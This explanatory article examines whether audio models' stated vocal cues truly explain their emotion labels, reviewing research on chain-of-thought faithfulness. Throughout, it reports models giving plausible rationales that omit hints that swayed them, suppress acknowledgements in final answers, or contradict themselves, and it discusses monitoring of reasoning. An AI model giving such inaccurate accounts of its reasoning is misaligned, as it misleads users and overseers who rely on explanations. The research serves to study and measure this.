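# Do an audio model's stated vocal cues explain the emotion label it gives?

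## What an emotion rationale is and what would make it faithful

Speech emotion recognition is the task of assigning an emotion label, such as anger or sadness, to a recording of someone speaking. For most of the field's history, the software returned only the label. Audio language models, which take in sound and answer in text, can also give a rationale, a written justification that mentions the speaker's pitch, loudness, pace or voice quality. The rationale does not necessarily describe what produced the label.

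*EmotionThinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several models on one recording that shows the difficulty. A female speaker apologises, says "I just stood in this line for an hour", and breaks off twice while trying to ask for something. The dataset labels the recording "sad". Qwen2.5-Omni, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, labelled it "angry", briefly citing the "tone and intensity" of the voice. EmotionThinker, a version of Qwen2.5-Omni that Wang and colleagues trained further on emotional speech, produced a full paragraph. It lists low pitch and energy (roughly, loudness), a normal pace and stress on the word "hour" as evidence that the speaker is "sad or frustrated".

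The EmotionThinker rationale is more specific, and its conclusion is at least close to the dataset's label. But it mixes claims that must be checked in quite different ways.

| Claim in the EmotionThinker rationale | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The speaker is a teenage girl | Records about the speaker |
| Her pitch is notably low | A pitch measurement, and a group of speakers to compare her with |
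| Her energy is low | A loudness measurement, again with a comparison |
| Her speech rate is normal | A count of speech sounds per second |
| She stresses the word "hour" | Listeners, or software that detects stress |
| She says that she stood in line for an hour | A transcript |
| Low pitch often signals a subdued state, and low energy is common in people who feel drained | Research on many speakers |
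| A normal rate rules out urgency or panic | Research on many speakers |
| These features, with the words, point to "sad or frustrated" | A reader can judge whether the inference is sound; only experiments on the model can show whether the model relied on it |

Only the second half of the table's last row is about the model. Every claim about the speaker could be true even if the model gave the label for an unrelated reason.

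The claim of low energy is doubtful, because the reference rationale that Wang and colleagues supply for the recording gives the energy as normal. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote that reference from automatic measurements of the voice. Wang and colleagues also print another EmotionThinker rationale for the same recording. It lists the same low pitch, low energy, normal pace and stressed "hour", but its conclusion is "frustration or irritation", with no mention of sadness. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal described high pitch, fast speech and high energy, and concluded that the speaker was angry. Qwen2-Audio, an older Alibaba model, described a light, high-pitched voice and concluded that she was confused.

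These descriptions cannot all be true of one voice, but each fits the emotion it is paired with. This pattern would appear if the models chose an emotion first and then described a voice to match. It would also appear if they misjudged the voice and reasoned sensibly from that mistake, so we cannot tell from the text alone which happened.

### Acoustic cues

An acoustic cue is a measurable property of the voice. For earlier emotion recognition software, engineers computed a fixed list of such measurements for each recording and trained a classifier on them. *Why Tell an Audio Language Model What It Can Already Hear?* (Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller, 2026) sorts one standard list, eGeMAPS, into six cues. Energy is loudness. Pitch is the fundamental frequency, the rate at which the vocal folds open and close. Brightness is the balance of high against low frequencies, and dynamics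 is how quickly the mix of frequencies changes. Formants are the resonances of the vocal tract. Voice quality covers the share of noise in the voice and small irregularities between one vocal-fold cycle and the next, in timing (jitter) and in strength (shimmer). Listeners hear these as roughness or breathiness.

Speaking rate and word stress, which both appear in the EmotionThinker rationale, take more work to measure. Wang and colleagues estimated rate by aligning the individual speech sounds with the recording and accounting for its duration. They used a separate trained model for stress, so that measurement is itself a prediction.

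Words such as "low" are also true or false only relative to a comparison group. For most cues, Tsangko and colleagues sorted recordings into five bins, from very low to very high, according to where each recording falls within its dataset. They set the pitch bins separately for adult men and women, because a pitch that is low for a woman may be high for a man. Someone who checks "notably low" against a different population could reach a different verdict on the same voice.

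Vocal cues correlate only loosely with emotions. Wang and colleagues describe angry speech as typically high in energy with sharp intonation, and sad speech as low in pitch and slow. In the recordings that Tsangko and colleagues measured, sadness clustered in the lowest bins for energy and dynamics. The woman in the line only partly fits the pattern for sadness. Her pitch is low, but her pace is normal and, if the reference rationale is right, so is her energy. Because the usual associations are common knowledge, a model's rationales could cite "low energy" for every recording labeled "sad" and be right fairly often, even if the model ignored the sound.

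### From sound to label

Audio language models usually do not compute these cues explicitly. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant design as a chain of three parts. An audio encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors. An adapter, called a projector in the survey, maps those vectors into the space in which a language model represents text. The language model then generates its answer piece by piece, using the converted audio and the user's written instruction as context. No part of this chain has a slot that holds the pitch in hertz. Any information the model retains about pitch is spread across the vectors, mixed with information about the words, the speaker's identity and the background noise.

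A model can give the label straight away, or it can first write out its reasoning step by step, which researchers call a chain of thought. Guo and colleagues put the difference in terms of probabilities. Let A be the audio, X the instruction, R the reasoning and Y the final answer. A direct answer has probability P(Y | A, X). With reasoning first, the model generates both R and Y, and the probability splits into two factors:

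P(R, Y | A, X) = P(R | A, X) × P(Y | A, X, R)

The last factor still includes A because the model can access the recording even after it writes its reasoning. The architecture therefore allows the label to depend directly on the sound and bypass R entirely. If the model gives the label first and the rationale afterwards, that rationale cannot have influenced the label.

A model with access to the sound does not necessarily use it either. Tsangko and colleagues measured the six cues in each recording and added the results to the prompt as words, leaving the audio unchanged. On a four-emotion task, Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3 improved from 0.754 to 0.776 in average recall (the share of each emotion's recordings that the model labels correctly, averaged over the emotions). Qwen2.5-Omni improved from 0.541 to 0.582. When Audio Flamingo 3 received cue words from other recordings, it scored only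 0.760, so most of its gain came from the correct content rather than the extra text. The audio already contained that content, so Tsangko and colleagues infer that the models leave some of the vocal information in their input unused. The gains are modest, but they are a reason not to assume that a cue affected the label just because it is audible.

### The recordings and their labels

Tests of emotion rationales use a handful of datasets, and the choice of dataset affects what a test can show. IEMOCAP contains about twelve hours of actors performing in pairs, in scripted and improvised scenarios designed to bring out emotion. MELD contains some 13,000 utterances from the television series *Friends*. In both, the words convey much of the emotion. A reader can guess from the words alone that a person who has just stood in line for an hour is unhappy, and so can a model with a good transcript.

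Fixed-sentence recordings prevent a model from inferring the emotion from the words. In RAVDESS, 24 actors speak the same two neutral sentences, one about kids talking by a door and one about dogs sitting by it, in a range of emotions. CREMA-D does the same with 91 actors and twelve sentences. Because the words are the same whatever the emotion, above-chance accuracy has to come from the voice. EmotionThinker reached 71.6% on RAVDESS without having trained on it, compared with 77.7% on IEMOCAP and 59.7% on MELD. It evidently uses something in the voice, but we can't tell which cue from accuracy alone. Fixed-sentence recordings are also less realistic, since people seldom say such neutral sentences in a rage.

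The reference label in all these datasets is a human judgement or intention, not a measurement of what anyone felt. Several annotators labelled the IEMOCAP recordings, and listeners differ over the same voice. In RAVDESS the label is the emotion the actor meant to perform, which listeners may not recognise. Researchers then simplify the labels. The usual four-way version of IEMOCAP, which Tsangko and colleagues also used, merges "excited" into "happy", keeps "angry", "neutral" and "sad", and discards the rest. The nine categories in Wang and colleagues' training data also leave out frustration, yet their reference rationale for the woman in the line ends on "sadness or subdued frustration". A model that labelled her "frustrated" would be marked wrong, although many listeners might agree with it.

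### Plausible and faithful

A rationale can be faithful even when the label is wrong. Qwen2.5-Omni's label "angry" disagrees with the dataset, but the model's representation of the voice's intensity quite possibly produced that label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, say that a test of explanations should treat a model's errors exactly as it treats its successes, and so should not rely on the correct answers.

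Jacovi and Goldberg's paper, which concerns text models, separates two properties that researchers had often treated as one. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning that led to the model's output. It can have either property without the other. They give the example of a text generator trained on written explanations, whose own explanations can be plausible without any guarantee of being faithful. The same applies to emotion rationales, because a model trained on fluent descriptions of sad voices will produce similar descriptions, which may not reflect how it chose the label.

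Readers cannot tell from the text whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning. If they could, Jacovi and Goldberg argue, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. In a small example from Wang and colleagues, four reviewers scored 20 outputs from each of five models on a five-point scale. Qwen2.5-Omni received 4.2 for how convincingly its rationales connected the cues to the emotion, but only 2.4 for whether the stated facts matched the recording. EmotionThinker received 4.5 and 3.7. The reviewers evidently found reasoning persuasive even where its facts were poor. Neither score measures faithfulness, so even full marks on both would not show what produced the label.

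An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

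The stakes are highest when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads an explanation of a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the program's real reasoning. The European Union's AI Act has prohibited emotion recognition in workplaces and education institutions since February 2025 and lists other uses of it as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to inform the people exposed to it, as the Commission explains in *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set 2 December 2027 as the start date for the main requirements for high-risk systems of this type.

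The Act also gives people a right to an explanation. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person significantly harmed by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in it. The amending regulation did not postpone that article, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is uncertain how much protection the right gives before December 2027. An organization might be tempted to answer such a demand with a fluent rationale, but an unfaithful one would satisfy the person while misinforming them.

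Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the two differ. They propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. For emotion rationales, a useful finding might be that a model's remarks about loudness are faithful for angry speech but not for sad speech. The degree of faithfulness is also hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary with the task and the model. It calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

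### Four questions about a rationale

Because no single test measures faithfulness, it helps to break the problem into questions that have tests of their own:

- Agreement: does the rationale argue for the label that the model gave?
- Dependence: does changing the rationale change the label?
- Acoustic accuracy: is what the rationale says about the voice true of the recording?
- Cue attribution: is the cue that the rationale names the one that moved the label?

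Checking agreement requires only the model's output, and checking acoustic accuracy requires the output and the recording. Checking dependence and cue attribution requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the rationale, the audio, the prompt or the inside of the model, made to see what else changes. The results of the four tests are surprisingly independent. For example, if EmotionThinker labels the woman in the line "sad", its rationale could pass any three of the tests and fail the other one.

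The actual rationale looks weakest on acoustic accuracy, because EmotionThinker describes the energy as low and the reference describes it as normal. But a model could misjudge the loudness, write "low energy" and choose the label "sad" as a result, so that amplifying the recording or editing the phrase to "high energy" would change the label to "angry". In that case, the rationale would support the label the model gave, the label would depend on the rationale, and energy would be the cue that mattered, so the rationale would be faithful despite being wrong about the energy. Acoustic accuracy is therefore not strictly a component of faithfulness, but anyone who relies on a rationale to learn about the speaker still needs it.

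Agreement fails if the version that ends in "frustration or irritation" is followed by the label "sad". Suppose this time that the voice is as low and quiet as described. The model might infer "sad" from the sentences about low pitch and low energy and disregard the closing sentence. In that case, changing either those acoustic sentences or the recording's pitch and loudness would change the label. But a reader would find that the rationale supports a different emotion from the label.

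Dependence fails when the rationale has no effect on the label. Suppose a voice is low and quiet, and the rationale cites these cues as evidence of sadness. Raising the pitch and loudness of the recording changes the label from "sad" to "angry". But for the original recording, the label remains "sad" even if a researcher deletes the rationale or replaces it with a paragraph supporting anger. Although the rationale is correct about the cues, the model derives the label directly from the audio, so revising the rationale would not correct a wrong label.

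Cue attribution can fail even when the rationale describes the voice accurately, its cues support the label, and rewriting it changes the label. For example, all three may hold for a low, quiet recording that the model labels "sad". A researcher then raises the pitch and loudness without changing the words, and the model still writes "low pitch" and "low energy" and labels the recording "sad". The model inferred both the emotion and the voice that ought to go with it from the sentence about standing in line for an hour, so its description of the original recording was accurate by luck. Text dominance, the tendency to judge emotion from the words when words and voice disagree, makes this more than a theoretical possibility.

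## What research on text models found about stated reasoning

Most tests of faithfulness come from research on text-only language models, where a researcher can change one sentence and know exactly what changed. There are two kinds. In a hint test, the researcher adds something to the prompt that is likely to sway the answer, then checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In a reasoning-edit test, the researcher measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning by altering the reasoning, leaving the prompt alone, and checking whether the answer changes. Hint tests are closer to cue attribution because they compare the stated reasons with a known influence.

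### Hint tests

In one of the most cited hint tests, the hint was implicit in the order of the answer options. Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), gave models multiple-choice prompts with the options in the example questions reordered so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the ordering, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026). The explanations instead gave reasons based on the chosen option's content. The post *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as evidence against a simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

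Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the method, with six kinds of hint, to models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is complete.

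Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 exam-style questions that each had four options. The procedure was as follows:

1. The model answers a question with no hint.
2. The model answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, which Young picked at random.
3. If the answer switches to the hinted option, Young counts the hint as an influence. All other runs drop out.
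4. For the runs that remain, a second language model reads the reasoning and judges whether it relies on the hint or merely mentions it.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young obtained 10,276 influenced answers from 41,832 runs. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's active parameter count barely predicted its rate.

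Young also scored the same answers a second way, using a keyword search to count any reasoning that contained phrases such as "the professor believes" and a panel of three language models to judge the rest.

| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged, by the Claude judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% | 97.3% |
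| Tags in the prompt give this option as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this letter | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion is the second least acknowledged hint by one method and the most acknowledged by the other. This is probably partly because a model can name the professor in its reasoning but still present the answer as its own conclusion, which a keyword search would count as acknowledgement and a strict judge would not. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper on the same answers, concludes that a faithfulness rate is not an objective property of a model. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader criterion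 for acknowledgement.

The result also depends on which text the judge reads. Reasoning models write a long working section and then a short answer. By a rough keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the working sections but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, although a short answer leaves out most things anyway. In either case, someone who reads only the final answer misses most of the acknowledgements.

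Training also affects how often models describe a cue's influence. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

Hint tests have two weaknesses that affect how to read these rates. First, a changed answer does not prove that the hint changed it. In the version of the test that Anthropic reported with the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model counted as having used the hint if it failed a question without it and then answered correctly with it. The evaluation group METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 hard science questions without hints. The model answered 52 incorrectly the first time, and 16 of those correctly the second time. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) points out that when an answer changes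 for reasons other than the hint, the model has no use of the hint to mention, so the test would wrongly count its silence as unfaithfulness.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests also confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A short explanation cannot list every influence on an answer, so it may omit the hint and still describe other steps correctly. They tested three small models, and the standard hint test marked at least 80% of the influenced answers as unfaithful. They then sampled each answer many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Google's Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts in close to 90% of cases, while the other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was a metadata tag or a visual mark beside an option, extra attempts barely increased the number of cases in which the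 models mentioned it.

The Gemma result suggests that some omissions are due to chance and brevity. But a user normally reads one explanation, not the most complete of 16, so the hint is still missing for that user. Chance and brevity could explain why an emotion rationale leaves out a minor cue, but a rationale that attributes the label to a low voice when the words decided it gives a wrong reason, not just an incomplete one.

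Zaman and Srivastava also found that an unmentioned hint can act partly through the reasoning, by changing what the model writes, which then affects the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes something similar, in which hidden information biases a series of small choices while the text still sounds sensible. The reasoning may therefore help determine the answer without revealing what influenced it, which differs from the usual picture of a model that settles on an answer and then makes up a justification.

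Anthropic reports in its documentation that newer Claude models use planted clues much less often. This leaves few influenced answers to score, but the post *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* argues that the method has not become useless.

### Reasoning-edit tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected reasoning from a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model, with 100 samples for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. They then altered the reasoning in four ways.

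- Truncation: they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn, starting with none of it, and asked for the answer.
- Added mistakes: they replaced one sentence with a version containing an error, let the model continue from there, and asked for the answer.
- Paraphrase: another prompt reworded the opening sentences without access to the question, and the model continued.
- Filler: they replaced the whole text with a string of dots of varying length.

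Researchers truncate the reasoning or add mistakes to it to test whether the model had effectively reached its conclusion before writing the reasoning. In one question, 30% of a population owns at least one television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model must work out what share of the whole population owns at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%. Its answer clearly depended on the written reasoning in this case.

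Lanham and colleagues compared tasks by plotting how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the original reasoning it had, then measuring the area above the curve. A score of zero means the answer stayed the same however little of the reasoning remained, and a higher score means the answer depended more on the reasoning.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Dependence score, truncation | Dependence score, added mistakes |
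|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Mixed exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Harder school science (ARC Challenge) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
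| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model's answers depend most on its stated reasoning in tasks where it does badly without reasoning, and least in tasks where it hardly needs any. On the three science tasks, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, but the model wrote a fluent explanation for every question. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but added only about one point of accuracy, so an answer that depends on reasoning isn't necessarily much better for it.

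The other two edits were filler dots and paraphrasing. If the model used the extra text only as time to compute, dots should have helped as much as sentences, but they did not raise accuracy at all. If the model had hidden information in its choice of words, paraphrasing should have lowered accuracy, but it mostly left accuracy unchanged. These results hold for the model tested, but Barez and colleagues cite later experiments in which models trained with filler learned to benefit from it.

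Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. When the task was adding two to sixteen numbers, answers depended less on the reasoning for larger models and for easier sums. They concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning might have to choose a less capable model. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* repeats the comparison with other models, and its title suggests that apparent unfaithfulness can reflect accuracy. A model that already knows the answer will look unfaithful on this measure because reasoning cannot improve its answer.

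An unchanged answer is therefore ambiguous, because a model can reach it in more than one way. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, inserted wrong numbers into three models' solutions to arithmetic word problems and read what the models wrote next. Sometimes the model pointed out the error and corrected it, and sometimes it continued as if the correct number had been there. All three models recovered more often from large errors than from small ones. GPT-4 acknowledged the error in these additional recoveries, but Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 mostly did not mention it. A researcher who records only the final answer can't distinguish the two kinds of recovery.

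Models may also have several ways to reach the same answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after a researcher deletes the line "144 = 12 × 12". The model might have used that line originally, then reached the answer another way once it was gone. An edit can also change the answer because the edited text is so unlike the model's normal writing that the model behaves erratically. Barez and colleagues consider telling these explanations apart an open problem.

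The two kinds of test can give different results for the same reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava took explanations that had failed the hint test and replaced them with dots. In many of their settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting it changed in 60%. In those cases, the answer depended on the explanation even though the explanation had omitted an important influence. The two results are compatible because an explanation can affect the answer without being a full account of it.

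Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning can be faithful even if it comes after the decision, and that it can affect the decision without being faithful. A model might label a voice "sad" because it is quiet, then correctly give that as its reason. An edit test would find that the label doesn't depend on the stated reason, even though the reason is right. Lanham and colleagues worry that nothing ensures the reason is right, because the label would have been the same whatever the model wrote.

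### Contradictions without a planted hint

Both kinds of test involve artificial interference, which might itself have caused the failures. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning using ordinary questions and unedited answers. They asked models pairs of yes-or-no questions that differ only in the order of the two things compared, such as whether one river or lake lies south of another and then the reverse. Exactly one answer in each pair should be "yes".

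Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and no again when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. Its stated reasoning for the first answer was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. For the second, it was that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Each argument is passable by itself, so a reader would notice the problem only by comparing them.

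The dataset contains 4,834 such pairs, and each model answered each question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or towards "no" across similar questions, and the correct answer to the question it did worse on went against that lean. By this measure, 13.49% of the pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

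In many of the failures, the model changed its facts to suit the answer, for example by giving the same film a different release date in each response. Similarly, in the rationales for the woman in the line, each model described a voice that fitted its own label. In both cases, though, the stated facts or cues may have led to the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question may affect which facts the model recalls, and that the answer may then follow from those facts. They favour rationalisation as the explanation, partly because they could detect some of the lean towards yes or no in the model's internal activity before it began to reason, but they describe this evidence as preliminary.

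They measured what they call behavioural faithfulness, meaning that a model's stated reasoning and answers are consistent across related prompts. They distinguish it from "cognitive" faithfulness, meaning that the stated reasoning matches the model's internal computation. Behavioural faithfulness is necessary for cognitive faithfulness but does not guarantee it. A model that recalls the right answer to both questions and then writes irrelevant facts about geography as its reasoning would still count as behaviourally faithful. The very low rates for the best models therefore show that these models rarely contradict themselves in this way, but do not measure how often their reasoning reflects what they computed.

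### The dispute over what the reasoning is good for

Barez and colleagues conclude from such results that a chain of thought is not, by itself, an explanation. They set four criteria. Each step must be causally relevant, so that negating it could change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning. The reasoning must be complete, meaning that it includes every critical cause, though not every internal operation. It must also be sound, meaning free of errors in logic. They are inconsistent about soundness, because they grant that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning faithfully, but then list all four criteria as jointly necessary. The first three are enough to support their conclusion.

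Their best argument is that a language model processes many things in parallel, while written reasoning is a single sequence of statements. When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found one process that resembled a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, alongside others that performed addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digits and carrying the one. That is a plausible account of how people add, and the model could have learned it from text without access to its own workings. If this limitation is general, better prompts will not remove it.

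Barez and colleagues also argue that the mistake has consequences. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought methods and found that 217 relied on the reasoning as a true account of what the model did. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did so. An earlier version of the paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), reported 244 overall, so the figure is sensitive to the method. Barez and colleagues name audio emotion recognition among the tasks where researchers present written reasoning as making models more interpretable.

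METR accepts that models leave individual steps out of their written reasoning, and asks whether this matters for catching misbehaviour. It gave three models maths problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, which ruled out lucky guesses. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles hidden in emails or computer code. For each clue, METR measured how often the model could work out the answer without written reasoning. The clues it had copied from Anthropic's test were all trivial by this measure, with a success rate of at least 99%.

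The results changed sharply with difficulty. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not use the clue without writing something down, and found only three in which it plausibly neither showed the steps of its reasoning nor mentioned the clue. This standard was lenient because a model passed if it showed the calculation but lied about where the numbers came from. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue explicitly, they were unreliable even with complex clues. But a separate model that read the question and the reasoning, without seeing the prompt, detected clue use 99.3% of the time and correctly found none in 96.2% of the runs that had no clue. It did nearly as well when the clue was trivial.

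METR's strongest point is that a model's reasoning can be incomplete, and even dishonest in places, and still reveal what the model did. *Monitoring Monitorability* supports this more broadly. It found that leading models can generally be monitored, though not perfectly, and that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. However, METR's setup made detection easier than it would be in practice. Its prompts pushed the models to use the clues, and the runs without a clue involved problems that the models could sometimes solve.

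The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because they address different questions. METR asks whether a certain kind of behaviour took place, and a strange passage of arithmetic is good evidence that it did, while Barez and colleagues ask whether the stated reasons produced the answer. An auditor of emotion rationales faces the second question and rarely has anything strange to notice, because a reader would expect "low pitch and slow speech" beside the label "sad" whether or not pitch and pace had any effect. METR itself warns that simple influences may not appear in the reasoning, and gives the example of a model that takes a protected characteristic into account when it reviews a job application.

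### Reasoning an answer needs, and reasoning that justifies it

The results are easier to reconcile if we separate two uses of written reasoning. Sometimes a model needs the text to compute its answer. In a long sum, for example, a model that cannot hold all the intermediate results internally has to write them down and use what it wrote, so it could not reach the answer if the text were hidden from it. In other cases, the model can produce the answer immediately and writes reasoning because its instructions or training call for an explanation. That reasoning need not reflect the process that produced the answer.

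This distinction explains why dependence was low on easy science questions and high on algebra, and why METR found a contrast between trivial and complex clues. In *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, Dhoot reports the same pattern in eleven models, which readily follow simple hints but show the computation in their reasoning when a hint requires it.

The boundary between the two uses depends on the model and is moving. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, competition maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models.

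An audio model does not seem to need reasoning to label an emotion. It has the whole recording before it writes a word, and it only has to choose among a few categories, which older software did without any reasoning. Unlike a long sum, the task has no intermediate results to keep track of. We should therefore expect, by default, that a rationale justifies a label the model could have given anyway. Text models most often leave out what influenced them in this situation.

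That expectation could be wrong for particular models and recordings. A weak model might label voices poorly at first and do better after describing them, much as smaller models relied more on written reasoning for addition. A model may also need to compare the words with the tone to label a sarcastic remark, or compare how someone sounds now with how they sounded earlier in a long conversation. Whether it needs to write the comparison down should be tested for each case, starting with whether it gives the same label when it writes nothing.

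Reasoning can change a model's answer even when the model doesn't need it. In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, the model chose the right continuation of a text 71% of the time without reasoning and 66% of the time with it, so the reasoning changed some answers, more often for the worse. An emotion rationale could do the same if writing a phrase such as "low energy" makes the model more likely to choose "sad" when the recording points to another emotion. To find out, researchers have to apply the same edits to audio models' rationales while the model still has access to the recording.

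## Getting an audio model to explain an emotion label

Developers get emotion rationales either by prompting an existing audio model to explain its label or by training a model on written explanations. Either way, they also choose whether the model gives the label or the reasoning first. These choices limit how faithful the rationale can be.

### Label first or reasoning first

If a model reasons first, its label can depend on what it has written. If it gives the label first, the rationale depends on the label instead. With A for the audio, X for the instruction, R for the reasoning and Y for the label, as before, the probability of a label-first answer is

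P(Y, R | A, X) = P(Y | A, X) × P(R | A, X, Y)

The factor for the reasoning now includes the label, so the model explains an emotion it has already named. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls this order predict-then-explain and the opposite order explain-then-predict. *SCOTT* (2023), a method for training small text models on explanations, uses explain-then-predict because predict-then-explain doesn't guarantee a faithful rationale.

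Some prominent emotion systems still give the label before the reasons. The model in *Reasoning Beyond Majority Vote* (2025) writes a transcript, then the label, then its reasons. Mai, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Distillation with Fine-Grained Acoustic Cues for Speech Emotion Recognition*, trained a model called AECoTD to give the label and then a chain of thought. Their sample chain reads like a derivation, going through the words, the pitch and the intensity before concluding that the speaker is happy, although the model had already given that label.

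If a model gives the emotion label before the rationale, the rationale can still name the right cue. However, editing the rationale cannot change a label the model has already given, so there is no point testing whether the label depends on it.

Some answers that look like reasoning also start with the conclusion. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, trained a model to explain emotions in free text, and one of its answers opens with "The speaker is clearly excited" before listing the evidence. Whatever the format, an auditor should therefore find where the answer first names the emotion, because anything after that point may be an after-the-fact justification.

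### Free prompts and structured prompts

The simplest way to get a rationale is to add an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. *Plug-and-Play Emotion Graphs for Compositional Prompting in Zero-Shot Speech Emotion Recognition* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. Each model wrote its reasoning about a recording, then received the recording again with that reasoning and chose a label. Average accuracy over five test sets was 1.8 to 2.6 points lower than when the models were asked for the label directly.

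The results differed between datasets, which the averages don't show. Accuracy rose slightly for all three models on MELD, the *Friends* dataset, and fell for all three on ESD, in which speakers read the same sentences in different emotions. This would make sense if the models reasoned mostly about the words. However, the largest losses came on clips from Chinese films and television, where the words should help too, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Shi and colleagues suspect that irrelevant reasoning interfered.

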